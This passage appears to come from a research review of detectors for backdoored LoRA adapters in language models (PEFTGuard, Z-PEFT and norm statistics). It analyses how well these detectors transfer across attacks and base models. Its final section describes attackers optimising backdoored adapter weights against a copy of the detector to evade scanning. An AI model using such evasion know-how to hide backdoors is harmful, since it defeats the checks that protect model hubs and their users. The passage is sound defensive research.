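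The AUC helps to distinguish poor ranking from a poorly placed threshold. When the detector is trained on Syntactic and tested on StyleBkd, both the ranking and the threshold work. When it is trained on InsertSent instead, the ranking is still good (AUC 0.965), but most of the backdoored adapters score below the learned threshold. When it is trained on RIPPLES, the ranking is poor (AUC 0.662). About a third of the pairs of backdoored and clean adapters are in the wrong order, and no threshold would separate the two groups well.

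When the detector ranks most backdoored adapters above benign ones, lowering the threshold can catch more backdoors. A defender could use benign adapters alone and lower it until, say, 10% of them are flagged. Every backdoor that escapes then scores below that top tenth of the benign adapters. With an AUC of 0.965, only 3.5% of the pairs of one backdoored and one benign adapter are in the wrong order, so at most 35% of the backdoors can escape. With an AUC of 0.662, the same threshold could catch anywhere from none to 74% of them. The defender can't tell which case applies without labelled examples of the new attack, which are needed to calculate the AUC. Ten percent of benign uploads would also be too many for a large hub to flag, and at 1% even an AUC of 0.965 doesn't guarantee that the detector catches any backdoors.

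A defender cannot predict from the similarity of two attacks whether a classifier trained on one will detect the other. RIPPLES and InsertSent both insert text, but a classifier trained on RIPPLES reaches an AUC of only 0.670 on InsertSent. Syntactic and StyleBkd both rewrite the text, but transfer between them works well in only one direction.

These tests are also easier than detecting an entirely new attack would be. All four attacks have the same target answer, "World", and the same poisoning rate, 5%. The adapters share a dataset, base model, rank and target modules, so only the trigger is new. A classifier could do well by detecting that somebody had relabelled 5% of the news items as "World", whatever the trigger was.

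### Three attacks, a contrastive loss and averaging

To improve transfer, Sun and colleagues changed how they train PEFTGuard:

1. They combine the adapters for three of the attacks into one training set.
2. They train three networks on this set with a supervised contrastive loss.
3. They average the three networks, coefficient by coefficient, into a single network.
4. They test that network on the fourth attack.

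An ordinary classification loss penalises wrong labels. A supervised contrastive loss instead compares the vectors by which the network represents different adapters. It is low when adapters with the same label have similar vectors and adapters with different labels do not. Sun and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Khosla and colleagues for this loss, whose standard form for adapter i is

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_p log [ exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i·z_a/τ) ]

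Here z_i is the vector of adapter i, scaled to length 1, and P(i) is the set of other adapters in the batch with the same label as i. The first sum runs over P(i), and the second over every adapter in the batch except i. The constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count.

Suppose a batch contains adapter i, one other adapter with the same label, and two with the opposite label. If all three are equally similar to adapter i, its loss is log 3, or 1.10. With τ = 0.5, the loss falls to 0.14 if the similarity is 0.8 for the matching adapter and −0.5 for the other two. InsertSent and StyleBkd adapters are both labelled "backdoored", so the loss trains the network to represent them similarly, which should favour features the attacks share.

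Averaging the coefficients of the three networks produces a single network, unlike averaging their scores. The hidden units normally need to be in the same order in each network, since otherwise averaging mixes unrelated features. Sun and colleagues don't state how they initialised the three networks, but using the same initial coefficients for all three would explain why averaging works.

| Attack left out of training | Best accuracy after training on one other attack | Accuracy after training on three | AUC after training on three | Accuracy on the three training attacks |
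|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 61.33% | 93% | 0.922 | 93% |
| RIPPLES | 56.67% | 90% | 0.946 | 94% |
| Syntactic | 54.33% | 91% | 0.993 | 100% |
| StyleBkd | 95.33% | 95% | 0.989 | 95% |

Accuracy rises by more than 30 percentage points for three of the attacks. On StyleBkd, it is no higher than with the classifier trained on Syntactic alone, although a defender wouldn't have known to choose that classifier. However, accuracy on the training attacks falls to between 93% and 95% in three of the four cases, whereas separate classifiers made almost no errors on them.

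Sun and colleagues then removed parts of the method, using Syntactic as the attack left out of training.

| Training attacks | Networks averaged | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on Syntactic | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent, RIPPLES | 3 | yes | 50% | 0.815 |
| RIPPLES, StyleBkd | 3 | yes | 57% | 0.971 |
| InsertSent, StyleBkd | 3 | yes | 59% | 0.973 |
| InsertSent, RIPPLES, StyleBkd | none | yes | 68% | 0.972 |
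| InsertSent, RIPPLES, StyleBkd | 3 | no | 74% | 0.936 |
| InsertSent, RIPPLES, StyleBkd | 2 | yes | 85% | 0.988 |
| InsertSent, RIPPLES, StyleBkd | 3 | yes | 91% | 0.993 |

With two training attacks, accuracy is never above 59%, but the AUC reaches 0.97 when StyleBkd is one of them. From there, the full method adds only about 0.02 to the AUC but more than 30 points to the accuracy. The ranking was already good, so the improvement comes mainly from more scores falling on the correct side of the threshold. The table has no row for three attacks with neither averaging nor the contrastive loss, so it doesn't show how much the extra training attacks help by themselves.

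The held-out attack may have influenced the design. In the ablation, Sun and colleagues compared the variants on Syntactic, the attack meant to be unknown, and the method they report is the one that did best there. They do not say why they chose it, but if that result was the reason, the 91% is somewhat optimistic. Tuning to Syntactic can't explain the whole improvement, because the same method reaches 90% to 95% on the other three attacks, but they reserved no fifth attack for a final test.

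The results are also uncertain because they are whole percentages, which suggests that each attack was tested only once, on 100 adapters. If so, a result of 91% is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 84% to 95%. The detector may also have been trained on many of the benign adapters used to test it. If each attack had its own random split, with 72% of the adapters used for training, about 98% of the benign test adapters would have appeared in at least one of the three training sets. This would make false positives look rarer than they are, but would not help the detector recognise the new backdoors.

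### Z-PEFT and its statistics for each attention head

Pitzalis and colleagues designed their detector, Z-PEFT, specifically for unfamiliar attacks. They argue that a classifier given only spectral statistics is less able to learn patterns peculiar to one trigger than a classifier given raw weights. The 20-number detector described earlier also used such statistics, but Z-PEFT computes many more, with a separate set for each attention head (one of the units in a layer that compute attention in parallel).

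Llama-2-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and each head has 128 of the 4,096 rows in both the q update and the v update. Z-PEFT finds the singular values of three blocks for every head: its rows of the q update, its rows of the v update, and the sum of the two. It then describes each block with 16 numbers:

- the eight largest singular values
- the sum of the singular values, the sum of their squares and the square root of that sum (the Frobenius norm)
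- the largest value's share of the total, and the entropy H
- the effective rank, e^H, and the stable rank, (σ1² + … + σr²)/σ1²
- the kurtosis of the singular values, not of the matrix entries as in the 20-number detector

The effective rank and the stable rank both estimate how many directions matter. For singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the effective rank is 3.6 and the stable rank is 1.9. For singular values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, they fall to 2.0 and 1.0.

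An adapter thus becomes 32 × 32 × 3 × 16 = 49,152 numbers, compared with 1.07 billion in PEFTGuard's array. Z-PEFT standardises them and classifies the adapter with a logistic regression. With 49,152 coefficients and about 850 training adapters, many sets of coefficients would fit the training labels perfectly, so Pitzalis and colleagues add a penalty on large coefficients and choose its strength by cross-validation.

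They first repeated the experiment with one training attack on AG News. The table gives Z-PEFT's AUC, in bold where it is higher than PEFTGuard's for the same training and test attacks.

| Trained on | Tested on InsertSent | Tested on RIPPLES | Tested on Syntactic | Tested on StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | **0.999** | 0.829 | **0.917** | 0.882 |
| RIPPLES | **0.903** | 0.998 | **0.776** | **0.894** |
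| Syntactic | **0.880** | 0.601 | **1.000** | 0.959 |
| StyleBkd | **0.952** | **0.872** | **0.996** | 1.000 |

Over the 12 unfamiliar pairings, Z-PEFT averages 0.872 and PEFTGuard 0.815. The PEFTGuard figures match those that Sun and colleagues published, so they are not a new test. Pitzalis and colleagues also swap the rows and columns of these figures, putting the test attack in the rows where their own results have the training attack, so many of the side-by-side figures compare opposite directions of transfer. Correcting this changes which pairings Z-PEFT wins, but it still wins 8 of 12, and the averages stay the same.

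Pitzalis and colleagues report both AUC and accuracy for Z-PEFT, but for accuracy they set the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which a defender wouldn't know. They acknowledge this and treat AUC as the main measure. Nobody has therefore shown how many unfamiliar backdoors Z-PEFT would catch with a threshold fixed in advance.

### PEFTGuard tested by another group

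In a second experiment, Pitzalis and colleagues ran PEFTGuard themselves. They trained each detector on three AG News attacks and tested it on the fourth. The last column gives the AUCs Sun and colleagues obtained with the contrastive loss and averaging.

| Attack left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, new run | 20-number detector, reduced | PEFTGuard, original full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
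| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 | 0.922 |
| RIPPLES | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 | 0.946 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 | 0.993 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 | 0.989 |

Z-PEFT beats the new PEFTGuard run on every attack, but that run was limited. Pitzalis and colleagues stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours and almost three passes through the data, while the whole Z-PEFT procedure took 31 minutes. For PEFTGuard, they loaded the training adapters' arrays from disk as needed, because holding them all in memory would have taken about 3.3 TiB. The hardware they list includes processors and memory but no graphics cards. They don't mention the contrastive loss or averaging.

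The new run shows that Z-PEFT outperforms PEFTGuard when computing power is scarce, but not that it outperforms PEFTGuard at its best. The original full PEFTGuard method averages 0.963 across the four attacks, against 0.943 for Z-PEFT. However, the two research groups probably split the adapters differently, and Sun and colleagues may have tuned PEFTGuard on the Syntactic attack.

The detector in the fourth column comes from *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*. Even when Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on the same attack, its AUC was only 0.452 for RIPPLES, 0.413 for Syntactic and 0.640 for StyleBkd, so its poor results have little to do with transfer. They describe it as using five statistics from layer 21, whereas the original computes five for each of four attention matrices, or 20 in total. The original adapters also appear to change only layer 21, while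 those in PADBench change all 32 layers. The results suggest that five statistics from one layer are too few for ordinary adapters, but they aren't a fair test of the original detector.

*INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) studies federated training, in which many clients train adapters on private data and a server combines them. It also compares its method with PEFTGuard without running PEFTGuard. Its PEFTGuard figures are identical to those of Sun and colleagues, including the standard deviations, so they don't independently confirm those results.

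Their experiments give some evidence on whether different attacks leave similar traces. Each client reports only the positions of the largest changes in its adapter, and the server groups clients whose positions overlap. In the main tests on AG News, where all malicious clients use the same attack, the AUC is at least 0.996. When the malicious clients are split between RIPPLES and Syntactic, the AUC falls to 0.833, and with InsertSent as a third attack it is 0.888. A mixture of InsertSent and Syntactic still gives 1.000. The reported accuracies are consistent with tests of only 30 clients, so classifying one client differently would noticeably change the results.

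For all three methods, the weakest pairing of training and test attacks includes RIPPLES. PEFTGuard transfers worst when trained on RIPPLES, Z-PEFT has its lowest AUC when trained on Syntactic and tested on RIPPLES, and the method of Dogani and colleagues performs worst with the same two attacks. The rare-word triggers in RIPPLES may leave a different trace in the weights than triggers made of sentences or rewritten text, but none of these experiments identifies the difference.

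### Unfamiliar datasets

Pitzalis and colleagues also trained Z-PEFT on a large mixture of adapters from PADBench, covering AG News, IMDB, SQuAD and the two toxic-output datasets, five adapter types, and ranks from 8 to 2,048. Its AUC was 0.999 on new adapters of the kinds included in the training set. They then left one kind at a time out of the training set.

| Kind of adapter left out of training | AUC |
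|---|---|
| AG News, InsertSent | 0.936 |
| AG News, RIPPLES | 0.941 |
| AG News, Syntactic | 0.878 |
| AG News, StyleBkd | 0.998 |
| toxic-backdoors-alpaca | 0.635 |
| toxic-backdoors-hard, rank 256 | 0.887 |

The abstract of *Z-PEFT* describes an evaluation on unseen datasets, but none of these tests clearly leaves out a whole dataset. When AG News adapters with one attack are left out of training, those with the other three attacks remain. The test on toxic-backdoors-alpaca comes closest. Its trigger is different and all its adapters are new, including the benign ones, but it shares its source data, Alpaca, with toxic-backdoors-hard, which stays in the training set. The AUC on this test is 0.635, the lowest in the table, although Z-PEFT separates the backdoored adapters from the benign ones perfectly once it has trained on others like them.

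Pitzalis and colleagues attribute the drop to the different style of attack. The new benign adapters are another possible cause. In the AG News tests, the detector has trained on benign adapters from the same group of 250, so it has learned roughly what a benign AG News adapter looks like. It has no such examples for toxic-backdoors-alpaca. One could separate the two explanations by adding only the benign adapters from that dataset to the training set and checking whether the AUC recovers.

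More varied training data does not always help. For Syntactic, the AUC is 0.996 after training on StyleBkd alone, 0.910 after training on all three other AG News attacks, and 0.878 with the full mixture. For RIPPLES, it rises from at most 0.872 with a single attack to 0.926 with all three and 0.941 with the full mixture. A more worrying drop occurs on toxic-backdoors-hard at rank 256. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained only on other ranks of the same dataset, the AUC was 0.9999. Adding the other datasets and adapter types lowered it to 0.887, even though some of the added adapters had the same dataset and rank as the test adapters. A logistic regression has one coefficient for each statistic, so it will perform poorly if a backdoor raises that statistic in one dataset and lowers it in another.

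Pitzalis and colleagues also calculated how much each statistic contributes to the trained detector's scores. Statistics that measure the shape of the spectrum, such as entropy and the largest value's share, contribute more than the norms do. This agrees with the earlier finding that norms are poor indicators when the benign adapters come from several datasets. The analysis suggests that the most useful statistics depend on the attack. The largest value's share and the kurtosis matter most for RIPPLES, while the stable rank matters most for AdaLoRA.

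AdaLoRA is again the exception among adapter types. When Pitzalis and colleagues left one type out of training at a time and tested on it, the AUC was at least 0.992 for LoRA, QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA. For AdaLoRA it was 0.263, which means the detector usually scored clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. They included AdaLoRA's diagonal matrix when they computed the update, so omitting that matrix is unlikely to be the only reason for PEFTGuard's reversed ranking on AdaLoRA.

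The most direct test of transfer between datasets would be to train a detector on IMDB adapters and test it on AG News adapters with the same attack. PADBench has both, with the same base model, rank and target modules, so either detector could run on them unmodified. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Pitzalis and colleagues report this test.

### Backdoors outside the tests

The transfer tests cover word, sentence, sentence-structure and style triggers, and most use a one-word label as the target. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), a study of how to repair suspicious adapters, lists several other kinds of backdoor. When a chosen topic comes up, a model with virtual prompt injection behaves as though the attacker had added a hidden instruction. A composite trigger works only when all of its several pieces are present. A multi-trigger attack plants several triggers in the same model. Sleeper-agent backdoors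 can depend on ordinary details such as the year mentioned in the prompt. No published test of PEFTGuard or Z-PEFT covers any of these.

The transfer tests also cover a limited range of payloads, with no adapters that write insecure code or leak private data when triggered. Every backdoored language-model adapter in PADBench was trained on data with a 5% poisoning rate, and a backdoor that needs fewer poisoned examples might leave a weaker trace. The tests also leave out backdoors in the MLP block, where most of the backdoor seems to be in the adapters from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to MLP updates or to attacks very different from those in PADBench.

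## Why a detector is tied to its base model

All the transfer tests so far kept the base model fixed. A hub hosts adapters for many base models, so it also matters whether a detector trained on adapters for one model works on adapters for another. Both PEFTGuard and the 20-number detector have good published results on several base models, but the researchers trained a separate classifier for each one.

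For example, the three 20-number detectors of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues differ in their coefficients, the averages used to standardise the numbers, and their thresholds (0.417 for Qwen, 0.389 for Llama and 0.377 for Gemma).

The published results are good evidence that the methods work on many base models if the defender first makes labelled adapters for each one, at least when the test adapters are made the same way. They don't show that a detector trained on one base model works on another. Sun and colleagues claim zero-shot transfer to other attacks, ranks and LoRA variants, but not to other base models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the need for a labelled calibration set for each new model family as a limitation.

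### Input shape

A PEFTGuard classifier cannot process adapters for most other base models, because the size of its input array depends on the model. With q and v as target modules, the arrays have these shapes:

| Base model | Layers | Input array |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 12 | 24 × 768 × 768 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 64 × 4,096 × 4,096 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 32 | 64 × 4,096 × 4,096 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 80 × 5,120 × 5,120 |

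Sun and colleagues tried to solve this by downsampling, which means shrinking the arrays for different models to a common size. They report that a classifier trained on the shrunken arrays still detected backdoors well, but they give no accuracy figures and do not describe how they downsampled. They also leave open whether the classifier would work on language models missing from its training set.

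Even if their result holds up, it shows only that one network can serve several known base models. The network could learn to recognise the base model and then apply a separate rule for each one. The defender would store fewer classifiers but still need labelled adapters for every base model.

Even if the arrays have the same shape, matching entries can mean different things, because the arrangement of internal coordinates differs between separately trained models. Huster and colleagues had the same problem with their digit-recognition networks.

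Testing on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat would isolate this problem, because its arrays have the same shape as those of Llama-2-7B. PADBench has 500 adapters for each model with the same dataset, attack and rank. Sun and colleagues could have run their Llama-2-7B classifier on the Qwen adapters without downsampling, but they report no such test. A high AUC would have suggested that the classifier uses something general, such as the size of the updates, and an AUC near 0.5 that it depends on how Llama-2-7B arranges its coordinates.

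Detectors that use a few statistics avoid the shape problem. The 20-number detector computes the same 20 statistics for any model with separate q, k, v and o matrices, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could have run each of their three detectors on the other two models' test adapters, but they don't report these six tests either. The statistics might not be fully comparable across models, because they all come from layer 21, which is three quarters of the way through Llama-3.2-3B's 28 layers but only slightly past the middle of Qwen2.5-3B's 36.

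### How adapters differ between model families

In a separate analysis, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 Qwen, Llama and Gemma adapters across models. They averaged each of their five statistics over all the updates in an adapter, then standardised the averages so that the five numbers describe how the adapter differs from the average one. The cosine similarity of two adapters is positive if they differ from the average in similar ways and negative if they differ in opposite ways.

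Similarity averaged 0.322 between adapters from the same model family and −0.154 between adapters from different families. Poisoned adapters from the three families did not cluster together, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues conclude that model family affects the statistics more than poisoning does.

Standardising centres the whole collection on zero, so the similarities over all pairs average roughly zero. If the three families are equally large, a third of the pairs are within a family, and their average of 0.322 requires an average of about −0.161 for pairs from different families. The actual figure of −0.154 therefore adds little information to the 0.322, and it doesn't mean that adapters from different families are opposites.

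The same analysis also suggests that poisoning has some effect common to all three families. In every comparison between two families, adapters with the same label were more similar than adapters with different labels. Scale each adapter's five numbers to a vector of length 1, and let b and p be the average vectors of benign and poisoned adapters in one family, and b′ and p′ those in another. Then

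(b·b′ + p·p′) − (b·p′ + p·b′) = (p − b)·(p′ − b′)

The left side is positive when same-label pairs are more similar. The right side is then positive too, which means poisoning shifts the statistics in partly the same direction in both families.

A defender could try to use this common shift by standardising each family separately, which would require only benign adapters from a new family. But the common part may be too small, because poisoning can raise a statistic in one model and lower it in another. A coefficient learned on the first model would then make backdoored adapters for the second look safer. The analysis is also only indirect evidence of how the detector would transfer, because it covers five averages, not the 20 numbers that the detector uses.

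### Two replications of the norm statistic

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* contains a more direct test, although it is a preprint by a single author and its groups of adapters are small. Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, a larger model from the same family as the original 1.5B model, and on Llama 3.2 1B, which is from a different family. The dataset, trigger, rank and number of training steps stayed the same.

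The 7B group has 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. Lelle trained three poisoned adapters, with different random seeds, for each of 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15 poisoned examples, and one for each of 20, 25, 35 and 50. The Llama group has 3 clean adapters and 3 trained on 25 poisoned examples each. The table gives the AUC of several statistics on each model. As before, the norm of each update is divided by the square root of its number of entries.

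| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B (4 clean, 30 poisoned) | Qwen 7B (4 clean, 19 poisoned) | Llama 1B (3 clean, 3 poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the norms | **1.000** | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average norm, all updates | 0.983 | 0.684 | **1.000** |
| Average norm, MLP updates | 0.992 | **0.697** | **1.000** |
| Average norm, attention updates | 0.900 | 0.605 | **1.000** |
| Attention norms divided by MLP norms | 0.992 | 0.526 | 0.778 |
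| Average entropy, MLP updates | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
| Average log ratio of the norms of B and A | 0.867 | 0.658 | **1.000** |

On the 7B model, none of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried has an AUC above 0.70. The standard deviation of the norms, which separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on the 1.5B model, correctly orders 49 of the 76 pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter. The best statistic, the average MLP norm, correctly orders 53. A threshold at its highest clean value catches 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters.

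With so few clean adapters, these AUCs are also compatible with no signal. For groups of 4 and 19, the AUC of an uninformative statistic has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so values between 0.34 and 0.66 would be common. The uncertainty is even larger because adapters that share a seed tend to have similar scores.

Weak backdoors don't explain the poor result. With 15 poisoned examples, average attack success is 96% on the 7B model, compared with 31% on the 1.5B model. Yet all the 1.5B adapters with this many poisoned examples score above every clean one, while the 7B ones have the same average score as the clean adapters.

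When the LoRA rank changed, a new threshold was enough to make the detector work again. On the 7B model, every score is far below the old threshold, so the detector flags nothing, and no new threshold would separate backdoored adapters from clean ones.

### How the random seed outweighs the poison

Lelle compares the increase caused by poisoning with the natural variation among clean adapters. The scores below are for the standard deviation of the norms, in units of 0.000001.

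| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of clean adapters | 104.3 | 61.3 |
| Average increase in poisoned adapters | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation of clean scores | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Increase divided by standard deviation | 4.2 | 0.26 |

The rounded figures for 7B give a ratio of 0.25, and Lelle's 0.26 presumably comes from unrounded ones. The increase is about one-ninth of that at 1.5B and the variation is about twice as large, so the ratio is about 16 times smaller. If the clean and poisoned scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a ratio of 4.2 would give an AUC above 0.99, and a ratio of 0.26 about 0.57.

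Most of the variation at 7B comes from the random seed. The ranges below include both clean and poisoned adapters.

| Seed | Adapters | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 57.3–60.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 61.4–63.8 |
| 42 | 10 | 62.3–64.2 |

Every adapter with seed 1 scores below every adapter with seed 2 or 42. The poisoned adapters with seed 1, however many poisoned examples they trained on, therefore look safer than the clean adapters with the other two seeds. Lelle attributes the differences to the random starting weights, but the seed also sets the order of the training examples, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

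Even the increase of 0.53 may be due more to the seeds than to the poisoning. The 15 adapters with 3 to 15 poisoned examples use the three seeds equally often, and their average score is 61.4, almost the same as the clean average of 61.3. Nearly all of the increase comes from the four adapters with 20 or more poisoned examples, which score between 63.1 and 64.2. All four use seed 42, which has the highest scores. Measuring how much of their higher scores is due to poisoning would require clean and heavily poisoned adapters for several matching seeds.

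Lelle suggests that the 7B model already represents the task well and needs smaller weight changes to learn it. This could explain why the scores are about 40% lower than at 1.5B, but it doesn't explain why the variation between seeds is larger. Size alone may not be the cause, since the statistic reportedly works again at 14B. Lelle also notes that testing another model of about 7B parameters would show whether the problem is specific to this one.

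More clean adapters would give a better estimate of the variation but not restore detection, because they can only raise the highest clean score. Lelle proposes measuring adapters against the average of several clean ones for the same base model. Subtracting that average from the final score changes every score by the same amount, so the AUC stays the same. Subtracting it from each of the 196 norms before combining them could help, but only if seeds and poisoning affect different matrices. A clean adapter with the same seed would be a better comparison, but the defender doesn't know which seed a stranger trained with.

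### A different statistic for Llama

On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation of the norms does not separate clean and poisoned adapters, and is slightly lower in the poisoned ones. Four other statistics separate them perfectly, including the average norm over all updates. The lowest poisoned value is only 1.1% above the highest clean one. One of the three backdoors works on only about 30% of triggered prompts, but its adapter still scores above all the clean ones.

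With three adapters in each group, a useless statistic has a one-in-ten chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other, and Lelle tried many statistics. Three of the four perfect results are averages of overlapping sets of norms, so together the four are weaker evidence than four independent results would be. However, the average norm was also higher in poisoned adapters at 1.5B, with an AUC of 0.983, so the result is probably not due to chance alone.

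Lelle proposes that the difference between the two models comes from how broadly the backdoor responds. On Qwen 1.5B, the backdoor responds to almost any mention of an RFC, a type of technical document named in the trigger. On Llama, it responds to prompts that start with "per", the trigger's first word, and even to one that starts with "perfunctory". Lelle hypothesizes that a narrow backdoor changes a few matrices strongly, while a broad one enlarges all of them evenly.

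The growth of the individual matrices on Llama doesn't fit this explanation well. The typical entry grows by 4.1% in the gate updates and 2.8% in the up updates, but shrinks by 1.2% in the down updates. These changes vary more than on Qwen 1.5B, where growth ranges from 0.4% to 2.9%. It is therefore still unclear why the useful statistic changes.

The norm method requires a defender to choose both a statistic and a threshold. Clean adapters are enough to set the threshold, but the defender needs poisoned ones to find out which statistic works on a new base model, or whether any does.

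A detector that runs the model transferred better to other base models in the same study. Lelle put about 20 to 40 different prefixes in front of malicious prompts and measured how often each prefix got the prompts past the filter. The detection score is the highest success rate minus the average. A threshold of 0.025, taken from the 1.5B model, correctly classified one clean and six poisoned adapters on Qwen 7B, and one clean and three poisoned adapters on Llama. A success rate always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the scale of a norm depends on the model. But the detector needs suitable prefixes. When Lelle tested another trigger on the 1.5B model and excluded all prefixes resembling it, the poisoned adapters scored between 0.019 and 0.031, and a clean one scored 0.029.

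### PEFTGuard's success on larger models

PEFTGuard is almost perfect on base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence of a backdoor doesn't always disappear from the weights of larger models. This does not contradict Lelle's results, because the two experiments differ in several ways:

| | PEFTGuard experiments on 7B to 13B models | Norm experiment on Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 256 | 16 |
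| Target modules | q and v | all attention and MLP matrices |
| Poisoned share of training data | 5% | 0.5% to 8.4% |
| Task | following instructions, with toxic output as the payload | labelling prompts as injections or benign |
| Input to the detector | every entry of the updates | one number per adapter |
| Labelled adapters for training | 360 | 4 clean ones to set a threshold |

Of Lelle's 19 poisoned adapters, 17 were trained on data with a smaller poisoned share than the adapters in PADBench. PEFTGuard also learns from individual weights, so it can use patterns that are lost when an adapter is reduced to a single number. PADBench doesn't document its random seeds, which may also matter, because adapters that shared their starting values would show much less of the variation that hides the poison on Qwen 7B.

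To find the cause, one could run each detector on the other study's kind of adapter. Computing the norm statistics on PADBench's Llama-2-7B adapters would need no new training. Testing PEFTGuard on Lelle's kind of adapter would require training several hundred more rank-16 adapters for Qwen 7B, with different seeds in the training and test sets. If the norms separate poisoned from clean adapters in PADBench but PEFTGuard fails on the Qwen adapters, the difference comes from the adapters. If PEFTGuard succeeds on both collections and the norms fail on both, it comes from the detector. If the results are mixed, one would need to change the rank, the poisoned share and the task one at a time.

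### The cost of a new base model

Until a detector transfers between base models, a defender has to make labelled adapters for each one. The sizes of existing collections give an idea of how many:

| What the defender makes for one base model | Benign | Backdoored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful PEFTGuard training and validation sets | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| One standard PADBench set, including test adapters | 250 | 250 | 500 |
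| Four attacks on one dataset, sharing the benign adapters | 250 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Calibration and test sets for the 20-number detector | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Everything in PADBench for Llama-2-7B | 3,900 | 5,400 | 9,300 |

A standard set of 500 adapters covers one attack, one dataset and one choice of target modules. PADBench has only one such set for most of its other language models. A classifier trained on a single attack usually misses others, so a defender who doesn't know the attack would more realistically need 1,250 adapters per base model. Ten base models would require 12,500 adapters, nearly as many as PADBench contains in total. Covering more datasets or choices of target modules would require more.

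Each adapter takes fairly little compute to train. Lelle's recipe uses 200 steps of 16 examples, or 3,200 examples per adapter, so 1,250 adapters would take 4 million examples. Larger base models and longer training need more compute. Storing 1,250 rank-256 adapters for q and v on Llama-2-7B would also take about 335 GB at two bytes per number.

The defender might not need a separate collection of adapters for every model on a hub. Many models are fine-tuned versions of another model and keep its arrangement of units, so a detector for the original may also work on adapters for the fine-tuned versions. None of the three studies tested this.

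The defender also has to know which base model an upload belongs to, and the labels on hubs are often wrong, as in the sample for *Audit Before You Merge*. Matrix shapes can reveal only some of these errors. With q and v as target modules, an adapter for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat has matrices of the same shapes as one for Llama-2-7B, so a PEFTGuard classifier for the wrong base model would classify it without any warning.

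## Adapters altered to avoid detection

The backdoored adapters described so far came from ordinary training on poisoned data, with no attempt to make them look benign. An attacker who expects a hub to scan uploads has a reason to disguise a backdoored adapter. Sun and colleagues therefore also tested PEFTGuard on backdoored adapters whose weights they had changed to evade it.

### Why the attacker has an advantage

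A classifier that examines only an adapter's weights relies entirely on data that the attacker controls. The adapter must do its advertised task and contain a working backdoor, but many different sets of weights can meet both conditions, and the attacker needs only one that the classifier labels benign.

The classifier was trained on adapters that nobody tried to disguise, so it may rely on by-products of poisoned training that the backdoor doesn't need. If so, an attacker could remove those by-products and keep the backdoor.

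Random changes to an adapter's weights are a poor way to avoid detection. In a simplified detector, the score is a weighted sum of N entries whose coefficients all have size c. If every entry is changed by ε in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the score moves by about cε√N. If the directions are chosen so that every change lowers the score, it falls by cεN. For the 1.07 billion entries in a PEFTGuard array, the second figure is about 33,000 times the first. PEFTGuard is a convolutional network, not a weighted sum, but image classifiers built from such networks have a similar weakness to small, coordinated changes.

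To find out which changes lower the score, the attacker needs the detector or something close to it. Sun and colleagues point out that attackers can use PADBench, a public benchmark of labelled adapters, to train their own classifier and adjust their adapters against it. The hub would never see the failed attempts. PADBench also lets research groups compare detectors on the same adapters, as Pitzalis and colleagues did with Z-PEFT, and a hub can train PEFTGuard on those adapters. The hub could use private adapters instead, but it would have to make them, and if they were similar to PADBench's, its detector might have similar weaknesses to the attacker's classifier.

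### The test on film-review adapters

The test used Llama-2-7B LoRA adapters trained on IMDB film reviews. Before they were altered, the adapters classified 97.1% of clean reviews correctly, their average attack success was 0.999, and PEFTGuard flagged all of them. Sun and colleagues don't state how many adapters they altered or which of the four IMDB attacks they used, although the high attack success suggests InsertSent.

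They assumed a well-informed attacker, who trains a copy of PEFTGuard with the same adapters and training settings as the original. They checked whether changes optimised against the copy also fooled the original. They tried 6 settings of random noise and 13 of optimised changes, which the table groups by result.

| Change to the weights | Settings | Labelled benign | Clean accuracy | Average attack success |
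|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Random noise | 6 | 0% | 0.646–0.971 | 0.793–0.999 |
| Optimised, under half labelled benign | 4 | 14–34% | 0.908–0.971 | 0.843–0.983 |
| Optimised, over half labelled benign, clean accuracy kept | 5 | 65–100% | 0.969–0.971 | 0.455–0.791 |
| Optimised, over half labelled benign, clean accuracy reduced | 4 | 71–100% | 0.000–0.834 | 0.000–0.408 |

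Random noise never hid a backdoored adapter. Even when it was strong enough to cut clean accuracy to 0.646, PEFTGuard flagged every one.

The 0% may not show that PEFTGuard can still recognise a backdoor under noise, because Sun and colleagues report results only for backdoored adapters. Noise tends to make an update larger, so if PEFTGuard flags updates for being large, it may flag noisy benign adapters too. Adding the same noise to benign adapters would show whether it does.

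### The cost to the attacker

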